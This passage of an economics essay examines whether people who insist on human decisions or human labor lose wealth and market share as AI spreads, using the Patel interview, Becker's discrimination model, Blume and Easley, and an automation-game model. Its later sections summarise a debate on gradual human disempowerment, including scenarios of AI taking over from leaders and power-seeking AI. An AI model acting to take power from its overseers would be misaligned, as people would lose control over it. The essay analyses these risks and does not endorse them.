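Imas and Trammell agreed on more in June than their essays suggest. Imas told Patel that if the variety of machine goods grows fast enough and the variety of human services doesn't, labor's share goes to zero however much people like human service. He called the number of new uses people find for computing power the ultimate question. Trammell still expected human services to remain a small share of spending, but said it could go either way. Both also expect that machines will eventually make some goods from start to finish, with no labor anywhere in the supply chain. That would be new, since even in computers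 and electronics only about half of the price now goes to capital once suppliers are included.

One piece of evidence in the conversation favors human work. Patel cited the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, although the number of transistors has grown at least a trillion-fold. Inventors found an enormous number of uses for transistors, but not enough to keep that share from falling. Patel suspects that AI has changed this, given the recent rise in chip rents.

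Imas said that economists lack the data to settle any of these questions. They don't know how demand for most things responds to price, they barely track which jobs appear and disappear, and the main US database of what each job involves is out of date. He would like to offer people two versions of the same service, one produced entirely by machines and one with a single task left to a human, and measure how much more they would pay for the second. Chan and Cutler's planned experiment on doctors comes close to this.

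Patel pointed out that no such survey can cover goods that don't exist yet, such as a drug that AI will invent and make, and Imas agreed. Economists can still study each new machine-made good as it arrives and ask whether its buyers spend less on people or less on other machines. Ride-hailing in Los Angeles is an early case. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the company Gridwise showing that drivers there have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though the timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo caused the decline.

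## Whether those who pay for human decisions keep their share of wealth and markets

New products change what people want to buy, but demand for human work also depends on who has money to spend. Suppose half of a country's investors insist that people run the companies they own, and the other half don't care who runs them. If the investors who don't care earn higher returns, they will own a larger share of the economy each year. Companies run by people will then get a shrinking share of investment, even if nobody's preferences change.

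### Paying out of spending or out of returns

Someone who prefers human decisions becomes poorer relative to others only if that preference lowers what she saves or what her savings earn. Suppose two people each own $1 million, earn 5% a year on it and spend $30,000 a year, one on human doctors, cooks and musicians and the other on machine services. Both reinvest the remaining $20,000, so they stay equally rich, although the first gets fewer services for her money.

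Now suppose she also insists on human decisions in the businesses she owns, and this cuts her return to 3%. If two groups start out equally rich and one group's wealth grows more slowly by g a year, its share of their combined wealth after t years is

1 / (1 + e^(gt))

With a steady gap of 2 percentage points, the group that insists on human decisions has 27% of the wealth after 50 years. If AI's decisions keep improving, the gap will widen. A gap that starts at zero and grows by 1 point a year leaves the group with 12% after 20 years.

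| Cost of insisting on human decisions | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points of return every year | 45% | 40% | 27% |
| 1 more point of return each year | 38% | 12% | 0.0004% |
| A fixed $2,000 a year for each $100,000 owned at the start | 46% | 43% | 39% |

A fixed-sum premium does much less damage. At a return of 5%, $40,000 pays $2,000 a year forever, and the remaining $60,000 grows as fast as anyone else's money. The group's share therefore never falls below 60/160, or 37.5%. But if the $2,000 rises by 3% a year along with human wages, it always takes 2% of the group's wealth, which has the same effect as cutting its return by 2 percentage points.

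The more firmly investors prefer human managers, the more wealth they lose. An investor who will give up at most 2 percentage points of return switches to AI once its advantage exceeds that, and keeps most of her wealth. If her preference is lexicographic, meaning that no difference in return would change her mind, she never switches, and a widening gap leaves her with almost nothing. The argument that fixed premiums only delay the switch doesn't hold for her, but she ends up with too little money for her refusal to matter to the economy.

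An owner can also make up for the lower return from human managers by spending less on other things. If she cuts her spending from 3% of her wealth to 1%, she can give up 2 points of return and still keep pace. If the gap in returns widens by a point a year, though, she will have nothing left to cut after three years.

### Savers who never have enough

Trammell drew a similar distinction in his conversation with Patel. If two equally rich people tire of machine goods at the same rate, they should save about the same amount, even if one of them also likes having a human therapist. Someone who never tires of capital, perhaps because they want to explore the universe, will save more than either. In the long run that person will have most of the wealth, and nearly all of the economy's spending will go to capital.

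Suppose three people start equally rich and earn the same return. The first spends 4% of her wealth a year on human services, the second spends 4% on machine goods, and the third spends only 2%. After 50 years, the third has 58% of their combined wealth and the other two have 21% each. The first person's share fell because she spent more than the third, and it would have fallen just as much if she had spent the money on machine goods.

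Patel thinks that a few such savers would be enough to dominate the economy and that they already exist. Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers, but he leaves most of his wealth in Meta, which uses it to build data centers. Imas replied that people don't usually want to accumulate wealth for its own sake, since they mostly seek comfort and then admiration. But he conceded that he had no answer if a handful of exceptions could own nearly everything.

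People like this have existed for centuries without taking over. According to Trammell, this is because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds, heirs had no easy way to make a fortune grow as fast as the economy.

Inheritance can stop wealth from concentrating completely. Suppose a thirtieth of all wealth passes to heirs each year, and half of the heirs insist on human decisions whatever their parents wanted. With a steady gap of 2 points, the share of wealth held by people who insist on human decisions settles at about 36% instead of falling to zero. With a gap of 20 points, it settles at about 8%. This protection would weaken if rich people lived much longer, or if trusts run by AI could follow their founders' wishes indefinitely.

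Imas suggested that evolution might favor a taste for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel objected that this depends on how people reproduce in the future, and Trammell argued that slow reproduction may not matter to people who live forever. Even if large families spread the taste through the population, the people who have it may not hold a larger share of wealth, because children divide their parents' fortune.

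### What financial markets reward

In a 1992 model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, investors repeatedly bet on uncertain events. If they all save the same fraction of their wealth, an investor who spreads her bets in proportion to the true probabilities eventually owns nearly all the wealth, unless others bet the same way.

For example, suppose the chance of a good harvest is 60% every year. An AI correctly forecasts 60%, while a human expert always forecasts 50%. Two equally rich investors bet against each other, one following the AI and the other the expert. Each splits her wealth between bets on good and bad harvests in proportion to the forecast she follows. The AI's follower gains 20% relative to her rival in a good year and loses 20% in a bad one. After 30 good years and 20 bad ones, the expert's follower has 27% of their combined wealth, the same share as if she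 had earned 2 percentage points less than her rival every year.

Thrift can make up for bad forecasts. If the expert's follower reinvests 98% of her wealth each year and the AI's follower reinvests 96%, their relative wealth stays roughly constant. In a 2006 paper, Blume and Easley showed that in an economy where people can insure against every event, long-run survival depends on people's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, but not on their attitudes to risk.

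These models have only one consumption good, so they cannot include a taste for human service. Their results suggest that such a taste is harmless in itself, but that mistakenly believing humans make better investment decisions is harmful.

The results have limits. Blume and Easley found that when people can't insure against everything, investors with wrong beliefs can survive and even drive out those with correct ones, for example because excessive optimism makes them save more. The 2006 result also assumes that output stays within bounds, which fits badly with very fast growth caused by AI. And it describes the eventual outcome, which may take centuries to arrive if the differences between investors are small.

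### Tastes of employers and tastes of customers

Economists have studied a similar costly taste in research on racial discrimination. The comparison concerns only the arithmetic and doesn't imply that the two tastes are morally alike. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker modeled white employers who dislike hiring black workers, even though black and white workers are equally productive. *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (Lang and Lehmann, 2011) describes a simplified version in which the employer behaves as if each black worker cost d dollars more than the wage, so he prefers white workers unless their wages are more than d dollars higher.

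Becker noted, and Kenneth Arrow emphasized, that less prejudiced employers make more profit and expand. Their growth raises demand for black workers, and if enough employers have no prejudice, the wage gap falls to zero. Prejudiced employers can then hire only white workers and survive, since doing so no longer costs them anything.

An employer who wants humans to make decisions likewise acts as if each AI decision cost d dollars more than its price. Competitors without this taste earn more and expand. In Becker's model, competition for black workers raises their wages because their number is limited. But companies can copy an AI system as often as they like, so an employer who insists on people can't expect AI to become more expensive. His costs match his competitors' only if human pay falls until R, the ratio of human to AI cost, is 1.

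Customers who also prefer human decisions can indefinitely sustain a business that pays for them. If patients pay a clinic the full cost of its doctors, the clinic earns as good a return as an AI clinic. A competitor can't win these patients by replacing the doctors with a cheaper AI, because the patients are paying for human doctors.

Customers' preference for human workers protects only the workers they care about. Lang and Lehmann expect customers' prejudice to matter most in jobs where customers know who is serving them, since prejudiced customers probably don't care about workers they never meet. Similarly, patients' preference for human doctors may keep a clinic's doctor employed but not its bookkeeper.

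Competition eliminates an employer's taste only under certain conditions:

- New firms must be able to enter. A hotel with the only sea view in town can pay for human managers out of what the view earns.
- Returns to scale must be roughly constant, so that AI-run firms can expand without their costs rising. If their costs rose as they grew, they would leave part of the market to others.
- The owner must need a competitive return. A firm that borrows at 5% can't survive on 3%, while a rich owner with no debts may accept 3% for life.
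- Other people must not punish firms for hiring the cheaper worker. Lang and Lehmann note that discrimination can persist where employers who refuse to discriminate face discrimination themselves, and that in the United States the enforcement was often violent.

Evidence on discrimination only partly supports the theory. Arrow (1971) acknowledged in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* that a simple model predicts segregated workforces and equal wages, and that only the segregation fits the facts. Lang and Lehmann describe a comparison of US states by Kerwin Charles and Jonathan Guryan that is more favorable to the theory. Black workers' relative wages were lower in states where the least prejudiced white people were more prejudiced, but the prejudice of the typical white person made no difference. The theory predicts this if black workers mostly find jobs with the least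 prejudiced employers. Over time, however, measured prejudice fell fairly steadily while the wage gap did not.

If AI follows the same pattern, the average employer's loyalty to human workers will matter less than that of the least loyal employers. With free entry and constant returns to scale, a few such employers could in principle supply the whole market.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Employers might still hold back if they saw that layoffs would reduce their own sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this as a game in which several identical firms choose at the same time how many of their tasks to automate. Each automated task saves the firm money, but the worker who loses it spends less, which lowers revenue at every firm in the sector.

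Suppose ten firms compete in a sector where a person costs $100 per task and an AI costs $50. A worker who loses a task spends $80 less on the sector's products. A firm that automates a task saves $50 and loses only $8 in sales, because its nine rivals lose the other $72. The table shows how the firm's profit per task changes if all tasks are equally easy to automate.

| | Nine rivals keep people | Nine rivals automate |
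|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps people | $0 | −$72 |
| Firm automates | +$42 | −$30 |

Each firm is $42 better off automating, whatever its rivals do, so all ten automate and each ends up $30 worse off. Each can foresee this, but a firm that holds back alone loses $72 instead of $30. An agreement to hold back would need to be enforced, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

In the fuller model, some tasks are harder to automate than others. Let s be the saving per task, ℓ the spending lost, N the number of firms and k a measure of how quickly automation gets harder. Each firm automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the firms' joint profit would be highest at (s − ℓ)/k. The excess grows with the number of firms and disappears for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss. Free entry doesn't remove the excess, since new firms divide the loss further.

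More productive AI makes each firm automate more, because each can hope to take sales from its rivals, but it doesn't change the rate of automation that would maximize their joint profit. If an AI produces twice as much per task as a person, a firm that automates alone in a sector of ten equal firms makes 2 of every 11 units sold, so its share of the sector's revenue rises from 10% to 18%. Once all ten automate, each has 10% again and prices are lower. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas don't conclude that better AI makes society poorer, because customers get more for each dollar.

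If an AI costs $10 per task instead of $50, owners gain even when everyone automates, because the $90 saved exceeds the $80 of lost spending. Owners therefore fall into the trap only while AI is moderately cheap, but workers lose their income either way.

The model leaves out any preference for human work. Customers pay the same price whoever does the work, and owners care only about profit. In the example, a firm would have no reason to automate on its own if customers paid a premium of more than $42 per task for human work. An owner who preferred human work would have to pay for that preference herself while her rivals automated anyway, just as Becker's prejudiced employer pays for his prejudice.

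Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model also covers only one sector and one period, so it can't show how wealth builds up, and in its basic version owners spend nothing on the sector's products. Imas told Patel that AI could shrink the whole economy only if the rich neither spent nor invested their gains, which he considers very unlikely. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that in an economy without frictions, lower interest rates would put the owners' extra savings to use, but they argue that this fails when rates are already near zero or displaced workers can't borrow. Their trap is more convincing for a group of competing mass-market firms than for the economy as a whole. They add that its distinctive sign, falling profits alongside mass layoffs, would require more displacement than has happened so far.

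### Two teams in competition

Critics and defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that predicts a slow loss of human influence, disagree partly about whether keeping humans in charge is a competitive handicap. In an online discussion of the paper, a defender of its argument proposed a thought experiment. Two teams, each made up of humans and AIs, compete for a week, and the team with more power at the end survives. The humans in Team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The humans in Team B ask for the same but add that they must stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but that its humans would no longer be in power.

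A critic asked why only one team could survive, and whether Team B would fall behind once or keep falling behind. If Team B's AI does what its humans want, it can pursue power just as Team A's does and let the humans decide how to use what it gains. It would also have to keep the humans alive, but the critic estimated that feeding everyone on Earth would cost only about 1% of world output.

The critic also considered a case in which nobody yet knows how to make AI trustworthy. Suppose Team B is anywhere from three months ahead to three months behind, with every position equally likely. Stopping for a month to work on safety lowers its chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3. If the work succeeds half the time, Team B's humans end up in power in one case out of six.

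That is a large sacrifice, but Team B makes it only once. A group that loses 10% of its wealth once and then keeps pace will have 47% of the total permanently. A group whose growth rate is 0.1 percentage points lower will have 27% after 1,000 years and almost nothing after 10,000. The critic thought the main disagreement was whether the cost would be one-time or continuing. He expected a one-time effort to get humans most of the way to trustworthy AI. The defender expected the cost to continue, because even a trustworthy system is expensive to check and teams that skip the checks move faster.

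The thought experiment is persuasive if staying in charge means approving decisions, because Team B then falls further behind Team A in speed as AI gets faster. It is much less persuasive if humans can stay in charge by keeping the right to choose goals and spend the proceeds.

### Owners who delegate everything

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends this second kind of control. Its author says he could compete by letting his AI systems make as much money for him as they can, without overseeing them. Human wages would disappear, but if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems earned wages, competition between easily copied AIs could push their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages. The author sees no competitive pressure for AI systems to own capital themselves.

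An owner who reviews her AI's goals once a year pays a nearly fixed sum for control, because the review takes the same time whether the AI makes a thousand decisions or a billion. Approving each decision would cost her more every year. She can therefore keep her share of wealth, but only by letting the AI make nearly all of her decisions. Her control doesn't help people who own little and live on their wages.

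A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that people can keep legal ownership of something while losing control over it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the king, who once had a large say in how to use it and now has almost none. Another participant objected that English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than a gradual, unnoticed decline, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and later overthrew James II. The objection weakens the comparison because it suggests that owners would notice a threat to their control and fight back.

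Owners would also depend more on the state. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but an owner whose labor nobody needs would have nothing to fall back on if a government took her shares or an AI manager misused them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also presents the best case its author can make for the other side. In this scenario, AI systems serve people's interests imperfectly but don't seek power, and companies gain an advantage by using them. Cautious people deploy less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Others change their beliefs to justify what they are doing. Wealth again shifts away from people with a costly preference, in this case caution. The author found the case more convincing than he had expected, though he still considers power-seeking AI and seizures of power by humans more likely dangers.

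### Rules that bind every competitor

A firm that insists on human decisions loses market share as a result only if its competitors don't have to do the same. If a law requires every bank to have a person approve loans, all banks' costs rise and their customers pay more, but no bank falls behind the others for complying.

The rule has to cover nearly everyone. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, a group of cooperating firms still ignores the sales that outsiders lose, so only an agreement among all the firms reaches the best joint outcome. A tax on automation can reach the same outcome without an agreement. In their ten-firm example, the tax would be $72 per task, the spending that each firm's automation takes from its rivals. A country that imposed the tax alone might drive automation abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest border charges like those some governments use for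 carbon.

The same arithmetic applies to countries. If two economies start out equal and one grows at 3% a year instead of 5% because its people insist on human decisions, it will have 27% of their combined output after 50 years. Its people will still produce about 4.5 times as much as at the start, and they may accept slower growth in order to stay in charge. However, the richer country could use its advantage to dominate them.

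*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic that leaders could prevent this, because only a few states and companies lead AI development, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century before their AI takes over. Others would have to accept similar bargains to avoid falling behind in the meantime. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate would have to agree on how to divide the gains.

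Governments could also let firms choose between human and AI decisions, then redistribute the gains. Suppose half of a country's wealth earns 2 points less because its owners insist on human decisions. A yearly tax of 1% on the AI-run half, paid to the other half, would keep the two equal. If the gap widened by a point a year, the tax would have to be more than 10% a year after 20 years, and the people paying it would have a growing reason to move their wealth elsewhere.
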